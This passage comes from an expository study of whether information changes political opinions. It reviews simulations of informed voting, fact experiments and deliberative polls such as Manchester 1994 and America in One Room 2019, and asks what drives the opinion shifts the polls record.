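The American result seriously challenges Bartels, but it has limits. The September estimate of 19 points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. If the November estimates are about as imprecise, they can't rule out an effect of ten points, the average difference Bartels found for individual voters. Sekhon also measured what people learned over a few months or years, such as where Reagan stood on defence, while the simulations describe people who have followed politics all their lives. And he acknowledges that voters may still choose differently than they would with perfect information, since attentive and inattentive people can share the same mistakes.

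Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also concluded in 2011 that general political information matters much less than earlier estimates suggested. According to the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011), his argument covers participation as well as votes, but doesn't rule out that other kinds of information matter.

A re-test of Bartels's model on the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 raised a more basic doubt about whether the model isolates the effect of knowledge. Bartels had inferred information effects partly from how much the model's fit improved when he included knowledge and its interactions with background characteristics. The re-test replaced knowledge with the number of adults in the respondent's household, which should have little to do with voting for president, and the fit still improved significantly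 in three of the five elections. With some twenty background characteristics to interact with, even an irrelevant variable can seem to matter. The re-test also compared the predicted effects of raising everyone's knowledge with those of changing their authoritarian or egalitarian values. The predictions were often hard to tell apart, which suggests that the simulation gave voters the psychology of well-informed people more than their information.

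None of this gives a value for *f*, but it makes a value near 1 hard to believe for presidential votes. Opinions on policy might be different, because a presidential campaign spends months telling inattentive people which candidate suits them, and nothing comparable happens for most policies.

### Who was ignorant about the Bush tax cuts?

One policy dispute was about whether information affects everyone in the same way. In 2001 President George W. Bush signed a large tax cut whose benefits went mainly to the wealthy. In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), Bartels asked why so many Americans supported it when most of them also said that income inequality had grown and that this was bad. He found that their support depended strongly on whether they thought their own taxes were too high, and hardly at all on what they thought about the taxes of the rich. Better-informed people viewed the cut more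 negatively. He concluded that its lead in the polls was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

Arthur Lupia, Adam Levine, Jesse Menning and Gisela Sin reanalysed the same survey in 2007 and objected that Bartels had assumed information would move liberals and conservatives in the same direction. When they let the effect of information differ between the two groups, they found that better-informed conservatives and Republicans supported the cut more than less-informed ones did. More than 96% of the Republicans whom interviewers rated as best informed were in favour. If ignorance explained Republicans' support, that support should have been weakest in this group.

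This is the problem of the missing interaction again, and both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a country has 500 conservatives and 500 liberals. With little information, 70% of the conservatives and 45% of the liberals support a tax cut, or 57.5% overall. With more information, 95% of the conservatives and 10% of the liberals support it, or 52.5% overall. Information lowers overall support by five points but raises it among conservatives by 25. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that ignorance increases support for the tax cut, which is false for half the population.

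Bartels stood by his conclusion in a reply in the same journal. In his book *Unequal Democracy* (2008), he also reported that conservatives rated high in general knowledge were less likely than other conservatives to say that the gap between rich and poor had grown. It had grown, and this was the fact that mattered most to his argument. These well-informed conservatives may have learned from politics mainly what their own side was saying.

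That possibility weakens both positions. If the best-informed Republicans supported the cut and the best-informed Democrats opposed it because they had listened most closely to their own party's leaders, their opinions are weak evidence of what they would think with more facts. Lupia and his co-authors were right that people with different values may draw different conclusions from the same information, and a simulation should allow for that. But a split between well-informed partisans could come from their values or from their leaders, and we can't tell which from the survey.

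### Giving people the facts

A fact experiment avoids this problem because it randomly splits people into two halves that have, on average, the same upbringing, interest in politics and exposure to party leaders.

Martin Gilens's 2001 experiments are the best evidence that particular facts can change opinions on policy. Before asking about spending on prisons, he told a random part of his sample that the crime rate had been falling, and these people were less keen on spending more. Before asking about foreign aid, he told others how little of the budget goes to it, and they were less keen on cutting it. KFF's 2025 poll on aid fits these results, though it was not randomised.

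Gilens also found that ignorance of specific facts made the most difference among Americans with the highest general knowledge. He suggests that general knowledge, and the mental abilities that go with it, help people work a new fact into their judgments. This is a problem for simulations because they use the top scorers' opinions to estimate what everyone else would think if better informed, yet the top scorers would change their own opinions most if they learned the relevant facts. In the 1,000-person example, the 58% would itself reflect ignorance of those facts, and correcting for that might raise or lower it. The finding also suggests that a fact experiment can underestimate the effect of information over time, since many participants lack the background to use the fact.

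Other experiments have found that information has much less effect on opinions. In 2000 James Kuklinski and four colleagues published a study of beliefs about welfare among residents of Illinois. Many residents were confident but badly wrong about matters such as the size of the average payment. The researchers gave some residents the correct facts before asking about welfare policy, and their opinions were much like those of residents who hadn't been given the facts.

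In another experiment, Kuklinski and his colleagues asked people to estimate welfare's share of the federal budget and to say what it should be. They then told half of them that the true share was about 1%, less than most had said they wanted. This time, support for welfare spending rose. The procedure let people compare the fact with their own standard, as with the woman who wanted a tenth of the budget to go to foreign aid. It also made any inconsistency embarrassing, so some people may have changed their answers to avoid looking foolish.

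Americans greatly overestimate how many of the country's residents were born abroad, and many scholars had supposed that this makes them feel threatened. In a series of experiments reported in 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin gave randomly chosen groups the correct figure. People's estimates became more accurate, but their views on immigration policy barely changed.

In a 2015 study of taxes and inequality, Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva showed random groups of Americans detailed information about inequality, tailored to each person's income. Participants became much more concerned about inequality, but their preferences on most taxes and benefits changed only slightly. The estate tax was the exception. Telling people how few estates pay it doubled support for it. Bartels had argued that people misunderstood this tax too, and this result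 supports him, since random assignment rules out the explanation that the informed participants were different kinds of people to begin with.

### When a fact changes a preference

The experiments on foreign aid and the estate tax each corrected a belief that directly linked what people wanted to the policy they chose. A person who opposes the estate tax because she expects her children to pay it has no reason to oppose it once she learns they won't. But someone who opposes it because he thinks taxing inheritances is wrong can accept the same fact without changing his mind.

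Correcting a belief that matters to someone's choice may still not change the choice. The woman who thinks that aid takes up 25% of the budget and wants 10% would still want a cut if she learned that the true figure was 15%. She would change sides only if it were below 10%. The belief about immigration may not affect people's opinions at all, because few people have a preferred share of foreign-born residents in mind. Their opinions might depend instead on whether they think immigrants obey the law or learn English, and they can't find that out from a population count.

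In the 1980s, the Dutch researchers Willem Saris and Peter Neijens developed the Choice Questionnaire, which takes respondents through this reasoning step by step. They designed it for a national debate on energy, in which the public had to compare ways of generating electricity, including nuclear power. Respondents receive a short description of the problem and a list of options, with the consequences that experts expect from each. They decide whether each consequence is an advantage or a disadvantage, score its importance, and add up the scores for each option. They then choose an option and are free to ignore their totals.

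Here is how it might look for a resident of the town that is considering a rent subsidy, with building new homes as the alternative:

| Option | Consequence | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise rents | Poor tenants pay less | +6 |
| | Taxes rise | −4 |
| | Landlords put up rents | −3 |
| | **Total** | **−1** |
| Build homes | More homes in three years | +5 |
| | Noise and traffic | −1 |
| | The town takes on debt | −3 |
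| | **Total** | **+1** |

She prefers building. If she learns that the subsidy would cost slightly less than she thought, she might change −4 to −3, which brings the subsidy up to 0. Her belief about the cost has changed, but she still prefers building. If she learns instead that landlords would not put up rents, the −3 disappears, the subsidy's total rises to +2 and she has a reason to switch. Even if the two facts are equally surprising and well supported, their effect on her preference depends on how much weight she gives to what each one corrects and on how close the options were to begin with.

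The Choice Questionnaire therefore gives people far more information than an ordinary fact experiment does. It also records how they rate each consequence, which helps explain their choices and lets a researcher check whether those choices match the ratings. However, experts decide which consequences appear. If the list for the rent subsidy left out the effect on landlords, every respondent's total would be wrong, however carefully they added it up. Adding up the ratings also treats the consequences as separate, although someone might object to higher taxes only if landlords end up with the money.

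People seldom get political information as a neutral list, and arguments can change more minds than bare facts do. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces. Readers' attitudes on the issue moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Their views on other issues barely moved, so the articles had not simply drawn them toward the author's politics in general. But each article was written to persuade, and Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of its facts and its advocacy together. A reader of one op-ed also sees only one side of the case. Someone who fills in a Choice Questionnaire sees several options side by side, but has nobody to question the ratings or point out a consequence that the experts missed.

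## How does a deliberative poll work, and how far do opinions move?

Unlike the Choice Questionnaire, a deliberative poll lets people challenge the experts and hear from fellow citizens who see the problem differently. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s to find out what a whole public would think about an issue if it had good information and enough time to talk it over. A public meeting can't show this, because the people who turn up are rarely typical.

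### What each step is for

The organisers start with an ordinary survey of a random sample. The sample should include people of every kind in roughly the right proportions, so that those who later deliberate can represent everyone else. Interviewers ask people's opinions before giving them any materials. The timing matters because people who expect to question politicians about crime on television start reading about crime weeks in advance.

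Participants receive briefing materials that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks the materials for accuracy and balance. People usually choose sources they expect to agree with, so many participants are reading good arguments for the other side for the first time.

At the event, the organisers assign participants at random to groups of ten to twenty, so each participant spends the weekend with people she would be unlikely to meet otherwise. A trained moderator makes sure the group covers the competing arguments, without giving an opinion. Moderators seem to stay neutral. At a large American poll in 2019, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

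Each group also agrees on questions to ask panels of experts or politicians who hold opposing views. This gives people with different opinions something to work on together, and it is easier than agreeing on an answer. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue that people try harder to get things right when they have to explain their reasons to others and think their views will count. Participants have more reason than voters to think their views will count, because there are only a few hundred participants and there are millions of voters.

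At the end, participants privately answer the same questions as at the start. Where possible, a control group also answers twice but receives no materials and attends no discussions. Suppose support for a rent subsidy rises from 45% to 60% among participants and from 45% to 49% in the control group. Four points of the participants' 15-point rise probably come from something that affected everyone, such as news about rents, so the estimated effect of taking part is 11 points.

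Several related methods end in a joint recommendation. A citizens' jury of up to two dozen people tries to agree on one, as did the citizens' assembly of about 160 people in the Canadian province of British Columbia. A deliberative poll instead collects each person's answers privately, without even a show of hands. Someone who must help reach a verdict may give way to the majority or to the most confident speaker, and Fishkin wants to know what each person thinks without that pressure. If the participants do agree, their private answers will show it. The drawback is that nobody has to make the answers consistent, so a sample can favour both lower taxes and a new benefit without deciding how to fund them.

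### Crime in Britain, 1994

The first deliberative poll was about what Britain should do about rising crime. Interviewers questioned 869 people, 74% of those they had tried to reach, and 301 of them came to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994. The organisers offered participants £50, a good hotel and a chance to be on television. Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. Luskin and colleagues found that the participants closely resembled the interviewees who stayed at home, except that the participants knew slightly more to begin with.

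The participants learned a lot about crime and punishment. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Across four questions on the legal system, the average share of correct answers rose from 53% to 71%. Scores on general political questions, such as how long a parliament can last, did not improve. Statistical simulations usually rely on these general questions to measure knowledge, and by that measure the participants would have appeared no better informed on Sunday than on Friday.

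Participants' opinions also changed. On 35 of 52 questions about policies and the causes of crime, the average answer changed by too much to put down to chance. Participants became more doubtful about prison and more protective of suspects' rights. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the strongest agreement, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for stiffer sentences fell from 4.18 to 3.79. Support for the right to remain silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. But participants still wanted tougher prisons, and average support for the death penalty stayed at 3.8.

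As in the simulations, much of the individual movement cancelled out. On the death penalty, 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. On a typical question, more than half changed their answer, and between 10% and 15% switched sides.

Some of this movement may only reflect the random answering that Converse found, and the Manchester poll had no control group to show how much to expect. Changes in the average are more trustworthy, because random changes tend to cancel. Something in the news could still have shifted everyone's opinion, although Luskin and colleagues could think of nothing obvious. They point to a 1996 American deliberative poll with comparison groups, where most of the participants' shifts held up when compared with those groups.

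### America in One Room, 2019

The best-documented deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a control group of 844 and 526 registered voters from across the country, 523 of whom finished the deliberation and the final questionnaire. Over a long weekend, the participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals before and after the discussions, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

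Fishkin and his colleagues were most interested in 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. To qualify, a proposal had to place at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with most of each party leaning the same way as its extremes. These are the average ratings for seven of them, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
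|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children (DACA) | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
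| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond ("baby bonds") | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of public investment in clean energy | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Some of these changes were large in percentage terms. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79% to 40%, while Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions in the control group barely changed. Bzdek reports in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that, in Fishkin's view, Republicans changed their minds on immigration after hearing evidence that undocumented immigrants pay taxes and commit few crimes, and Democrats had not realized how much the bonds would cost.

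The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 they converged significantly more than the parties in the control group did. The average gap across all 26, calculated from the published figures, fell from 3.9 points before the weekend to 3.0 after it, so about three-quarters of the disagreement remained. Participants as a whole moved to the right on economic questions and to the left on the other four subjects, rather than simply towards the middle. Fishkin and colleagues found that the gap narrowed significantly on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided the parties less.

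People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Anyone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so the comparison with the control group, where the same limit applied, is more informative. Participants converged significantly more than the control group on every proposal.

Supporters of the two parties also came to dislike each other less. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings stayed about the same.

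### What remained a year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, shortly before the November election, and after it. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared by July. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores moved substantially over the weekend, then moved much of the way back. The small change that remained largely disappeared when the researchers compared it with the change in the control group. The new warmth between the parties also faded.

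Other effects lasted. Ten months after Dallas, participants were more likely than the control group to say that they had political opinions "worth listening to", and they followed the campaign more closely. They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. Their scores on that question had not improved during the weekend, so they presumably kept learning on their own afterward. Something similar seems to have happened in Britain, where participants' general political knowledge had risen by the time interviewers returned ten months later.

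The most surprising difference was in how people planned to vote. Just before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group, close to the national result, and by 28.2 points among the participants. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91%, against 86% of the control group).

The weekend alone is unlikely to have caused the whole 24-point difference in the lead. If nearly everyone votes for one of two candidates, a difference that large means that about 12 in every 100 people vote differently. Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the weekend's shift in policy opinions raised the chance of voting for Biden by about two points, or six among people with moderate views. They also built a model that predicted the control group's votes from people's backgrounds and what they had said in 2019. The model was about right for most participants too,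 but it underestimated support for Biden, mainly among those slightly to the left of centre. This suggests that part of the gap already existed when the participants arrived in Dallas.

Fishkin and his colleagues think it does little harm to the method if changes in policy opinions fade. They see a deliberative poll as a consultation in which people give advice while the arguments are fresh, and they expect participants' memories to fade once they return to their usual friends and news. That view is reasonable if people went back to their old opinions because they forgot why they had changed them. A juror who can't remember the evidence a year later may still have reached the right verdict. But some participants may have gone along with the mood of the weekend, or had second thoughts when they heard new objections at home. Their later opinions might then be the better guide to what they would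 think if they knew more. The follow-up surveys measured how far opinions moved back but didn't establish why.

### Partial decay, and the polls since

A 2023 poll on how America runs its elections found that opinions lasted better. More than 500 people deliberated online, and the researchers questioned them and a control group again about three months later. The follow-up study in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* series gives these figures, from which the last column follows:

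| Opinion | Before | Just after | Three months later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for online voter registration | 30% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| Everyone for restoring released felons' right to vote | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Republicans for restoring released felons' right to vote | 35% | 57% | 48% | 59% |
| Everyone against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
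| Republicans against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 31% | 63% | 59% | 88% |
| Everyone for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Everyone for auditing a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

Typically about half of the shift remained. Republican support for online registration, for example, rose by 18 points during the deliberation and then fell by ten, ending eight points above where it began. Support for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, reached a majority only briefly.

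These figures probably make opinions look more durable than they were, because the study reports only changes in policy opinion that still stood out from the control group after three months. It omits any proposal for which support rose and then fell all the way back. The follow-up also came much sooner than the ten-month follow-up in Dallas, where participants had spent the interval in the run-up to a bitter presidential election.

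In July 2024 a poll called the Youth Vote brought together 430 Americans about to vote for the first time. Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024), an announcement from the university centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory, lists the main changes in their opinions. Support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 62% to 48%, and support for free public college for those who can't afford it fell from 66% to 56%. Opposition to repealing the Affordable Care Act rose from 52% to 72%, and opposition to banning the sale of new petrol and diesel cars rose from 45% to 59%. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote once they are out of prison rose from 61% to 80%. The share satisfied with American democracy rose from 29% to 58%.

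Earlier polls had asked about several of these proposals, and opinion had moved in the same direction each time. In Dallas, support for the $15 minimum wage and free college had fallen among Democrats, and support for repealing the health-care law had fallen among Republicans. Support for felons' voting rights had risen in 2023. Different samples at different events are unlikely to move in the same direction by accident, so one persuasive speaker or an unusual group of people can't explain all the shifts. But the same team ran all three polls and may have emphasised the same points in its briefing materials.

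The researchers surveyed the young voters twice more, before and after the 2024 election. Siu reports in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* that some changes of opinion persisted, but does not say how large they were.

More recent polls have been smaller. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, 175 registered voters met in Philadelphia in 2025 and gave their opinions on 65 proposals. Three-quarters were dissatisfied with American democracy at the start, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) reports that fewer were by the end. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The margin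 of error for a percentage is about seven points either way with 175 people and about 14 with 52. Polls this small can detect a large shift in the whole sample, but they provide little information about Democrats and Republicans separately. Stanford FSI's *NextGen Roundtable* describes a similar event for young people that the lab helped run in 2026, before the midterm elections.

### How large is a typical shift?

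The changes reported in newspapers, such as the 39-point fall in Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home, are much larger than usual. Across the 26 divisive proposals in Dallas, the average rating moved by about 0.7 points out of 10 among Democrats and 1.1 among Republicans. When Luskin and colleagues grouped most of the British questions into five broad subjects, average opinion on each moved by 3% to 6% of the scale's length. The whole-sample shifts announced in 2023 and 2024 were mostly between 5 and 20 percentage points in support or opposition, and striking results are more likely to be announced.

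Shifts of that size, like the simulated ones, change the majority only when opinion is already fairly evenly divided. In the British poll, average opinion crossed the middle of the scale on four of the 43 policy questions with five-point answers, all four about punishment or suspects' rights. In Dallas, one party's average crossed the middle on nine of the 26 divisive proposals, and each time the two parties ended up on the same side. Republicans crossed on eight of these, and Democrats crossed on the other, baby bonds. Averages can miss the loss of a majority, though. Only 40% of Republicans still wanted undocumented immigrants to return home first, but the average Republican rating stayed just above 5 because many of the others had moved to the middle rather than the other side.

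Almost all of these results come from people who developed the method or helped to organise the polls. "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark, and in 2002 Luskin and colleagues disclosed that fees from it paid for research at their centre. The Helena Group Foundation, which organised America in One Room with Fishkin's team, also paid for the research on the poll's lasting effects. Other researchers can use the data the team published from that research to check the calculations, but not to check whether the experts on the panels were equally persuasive or whether the briefing materials left out an argument that would have changed people's minds.

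## What changes people's minds in a deliberative poll?

Slanted briefing materials could move opinion as far as good information does, so a large shift doesn't prove that participants have come closer to what they would think if they knew more. That depends on what moved them. A deliberative weekend contains several possible causes, and each should leave different evidence behind:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would set it apart |
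|---|---|
| Facts learned | People who learn a relevant fact change more than people who hear the same arguments without it |
| Arguments heard | Opinions change when people hear new reasons, even if they learn no new facts |
| Private reflection | Opinions change while people read and think alone, before any discussion |
| Conformity in small groups | People move towards whatever their own group happened to think at the start |
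| Slant in the briefing materials | Groups that read differently weighted materials move in different directions |
| Wish to please the organisers | Opinions move towards the organisers' presumed views, even on subjects nobody discussed, and move back once people are home |
| Who agrees to attend | People who decline would change less if someone persuaded them to come |

Researchers have collected some of this evidence, but never all of it for the same poll.

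### Do the people who know most change most?

The main evidence for the role of facts comes from the 1994 crime poll in Manchester. For each of its five broad subjects (punishment, policing, suspects' rights, self-protection and the social causes of crime), Luskin and colleagues scored opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted an equation of this form:

change in opinion = a + b × (quiz score at the end) + c × (own starting opinion − group's starting opinion)

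Here b measures how much further people with high scores moved, and c is meant to measure the small group's influence. On four of the five scales, the participants who knew most moved significantly further in the same direction as the whole sample. Someone who answered all seven factual questions correctly moved further than someone who answered none, by 7% to 10% of the scale's length. On the fifth scale, which covered social causes of crime such as lax discipline in schools, knowledge made no difference.

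The equation uses the quiz score at the end of the weekend, not the improvement during it. Luskin and colleagues argue that a short quiz can't measure what its best performers learn, because someone who answers all seven questions correctly at the start can't improve their score. They are probably right, but using the final score brings back the confounding problem found in statistical simulations. Someone who finishes with a perfect score may have paid closer attention to everything, including the mood of the room.

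Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, say that information drives changes of opinion in deliberative polls, in the sense that the participants who end up knowing the most account for a disproportionate share of the net change. Two of their examples fit this description. At a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share of participants who understood how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%, and support for the republic rose by 16 points. At a Danish poll on adopting the euro in 2000, voting intentions barely moved, presumably because six earlier referendums had already taught Danes a good deal about Europe. However, people who have argued about an issue for years may also be harder to sway by social pressure, so the Danish result doesn't show that information, rather than social pressure, is what changes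 opinions.

### What happens before anyone arrives

In October 2007, the Tomorrow's Europe poll brought 362 people from all 27 European Union member states to Brussels. openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy* reports that by the end of the weekend they scored 16 points higher on a nine-question quiz than the 3,500 people in the original survey. They were already 10.9 points ahead when they arrived, so the weekend added only about five points.

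Some of that early lead may have come from participants preparing for the event, and some from differences between those who attended and those who didn't. Of the participants, 57.7% had at least some university education, compared with 37.4% of the original sample. Education alone probably doesn't explain the lead. If people who had been to university scored 20 points higher than everyone else, having 20 percentage points more of them would raise the average by only about four points. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing the EU probably also know more about it than others with the same education.

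Over-representing graduates matters less for opinions if graduates change their minds in the same way as everyone else. In Manchester, education made no significant difference to how people's opinions changed. This eases the concern about education, but not about unmeasured traits such as openness to persuasion.

To separate preparation from selection, researchers can compare the participants' answers on arrival with the same people's answers when first interviewed. EuroPolis, a later EU-wide poll, allows this comparison for opinions. In late May 2009, shortly before elections to the European Parliament, 348 people met near Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports their average answers on scales from 0 to 10, along with those of a control group of 729:

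| | April | On arrival | At the end | August | Control group, April → August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 → 5.10 |
| Fighting climate change even at a cost to growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 → 5.80 |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 → 5.61 |
| Seriousness of climate change as a problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 → 7.62 |

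On all four measures, more than half of the rise between April and the end of the event had happened by the time participants arrived, so the small groups produced less than half of it. Selection can't explain the early rise, because the same people answered each time. Reading, the news and conversations at home are more likely causes. The election campaign may have contributed too, but nobody interviewed the control group in May, so we can't tell how much.

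A citizens' jury in Australia suggests that private thought matters even after people have gathered. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that jurors' attitudes to an environmental issue changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. But a jury is very small, and if the information comes first, any change that either phase could have produced will show up in the information phase. Varying the order would avoid the second problem.

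### Randomising the order in New Haven

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues varied the order of topics in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. In March 2002, 132 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing two local issues: whether the regional airport should offer more passenger flights, and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Eight of the sixteen small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax-sharing in the afternoon. The other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire again between the two sessions.

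By then, all the participants had accepted the same invitation, received the same briefing materials and met the same hosts. The two halves of the group differed only in what they had discussed that morning, so any difference in their opinions on tax-sharing must come from the morning session.

The researchers measured those opinions on a scale from −1, for keeping all the revenue local, to 1, for sharing it voluntarily or with encouragement from the state. People who spent the morning on tax-sharing moved 0.31 points towards sharing, from −0.15 to 0.16, while those who spent the morning on the airport moved 0.01 points away from it. The airport group turned to tax-sharing in the afternoon and moved 0.32 points towards sharing over the rest of the weekend. Selection, reading at home and a general wish to please the organisers applied equally to both groups, so none of them can explain the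 difference at midday.

On the airport, by contrast, both halves had become less supportive of expansion by midday. Support fell by 0.17 points among those who had discussed the issue and 0.09 among those who had not, and it changed little in either half afterwards. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of this change happened at home. They suggest that discussion has less effect on familiar issues. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and only seven that mentioned revenue-sharing.

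Discussing the airport may still have had a substantial effect, because the gap between the halves is 0.08 points with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way. Also, the first interview was by telephone and the later ones were on paper. People sometimes answer differently on paper, and that alone could produce a change that appears in both halves by midday and then stops.

Participants' knowledge increased as their opinions changed. Among people who had discussed tax-sharing in the morning, average scores on two questions about it rose from 24% to 64%, compared with a rise from 27% to 34% among the others. But each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates, and it supplied facts and arguments together. The experiment shows that the session changed opinions on tax-sharing but not which part of it did so, and a panel that favored one side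 could have produced the same result.

Participants' rankings of the options also suggest that they were doing more than copying each other. Preferences are called single-peaked when everyone sees the options as lying along the same line and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite. This prevents cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For tax-sharing, the line runs from local control through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing to compulsory sharing. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line rose from 47% to 78% among those who had discussed the issue by midday, and from 56% to 63% among the others. Simple conformity would lead people to favour the same option, but people can see the options along the same line and still have different favourites. However, they may have picked up that view of the options from the experts,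 as Farrar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do small groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicts in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* that discussion usually makes a group more extreme in the direction it already leaned, which he calls group polarisation. If most members of a group mildly favour gun control at the start, they will hear more arguments for it than against it, and may also want to agree with the others. By the end they favour stricter controls than before, although nobody has learned anything that an opponent would accept as a reason for them.

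The Manchester poll had twenty small groups and five policy scales, which gives 100 cases for testing the prediction. Luskin and colleagues found that the group's average moved further from the middle of the scale in 46 cases and further from the average of all participants in 51. Members became more alike in 53. All three counts are close to the 50 expected by chance.

All twenty groups became less favourable to giving the police more power and resources, and all became more favourable to tackling the social causes of crime. If each group had been following its own majority or its own best talker, some should have moved the other way. The cause was probably something the groups had in common, such as the facts, the briefing materials, the experts or the atmosphere of the event.

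The small groups themselves had a slight influence on opinions. Luskin and colleagues estimate that moving a participant from the group with the lowest starting average to the one with the highest would shift her opinion by about 4% of the scale. The equation's c made this influence look much stronger, mostly because participants with extreme starting opinions tended to become more moderate whichever group they were in.

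Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, extended these tests to 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They looked for three distortions: homogenisation, in which opinions within a group become less varied; polarisation, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale; and domination, in which the average moves towards the opinions of socially advantaged members. They found that none of the three was routine or strong.

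This is good evidence against the idea that deliberative polls just amplify group pressure, although it comes largely from people who developed the method. But it is little help in judging whether the whole event was fair. If slanted briefing materials moved every group the same distance to the left, the members of each group would still differ as much as before, and over many issues the groups would not consistently move towards the extremes or towards the views of the advantaged.

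Sunstein may still be right about other groups. Deliberative polls mix people at random and have moderators who bring up neglected arguments, while many real groups consist of people who already agree. In a laboratory experiment that included like-minded groups, *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups discuss how to divide money and found that discussion made preferences more moderate. But dividing money in a laboratory is very different from arguing about gun control with friends.

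Random assignment also makes it possible to measure how much people influence each other, because chance gives some participants more liberal companions than others. The usual model predicts a person's later opinion from two things:

later opinion = b₀ + b₁ × (own earlier opinion) + b₂ × (average earlier opinion of the others in the group)

If b₂ is positive, people move towards the views of those they deliberate with. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization* refines this model and applies it to a large experiment on US fiscal policy. It separates influence on people's general left–right position from influence on their views of particular policies. Both kinds of persuasion occurred in the experiment, which gave little support to a general law of polarisation.

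A positive b₂ could mean that people were persuaded by good reasons or that they wanted their group's approval, because liberal group members supply both liberal arguments and liberal approval. Separating these explanations requires a record of what people said. Researchers who analysed EuroPolis discussions found that participants changed their opinions more often when speakers gave reasons for their claims, which suggests that arguments played a part. *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) also uses transcripts from a deliberative poll to test whether an imbalance in the arguments people hear makes groups more extreme.

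### Five explanations for the EuroPolis shifts

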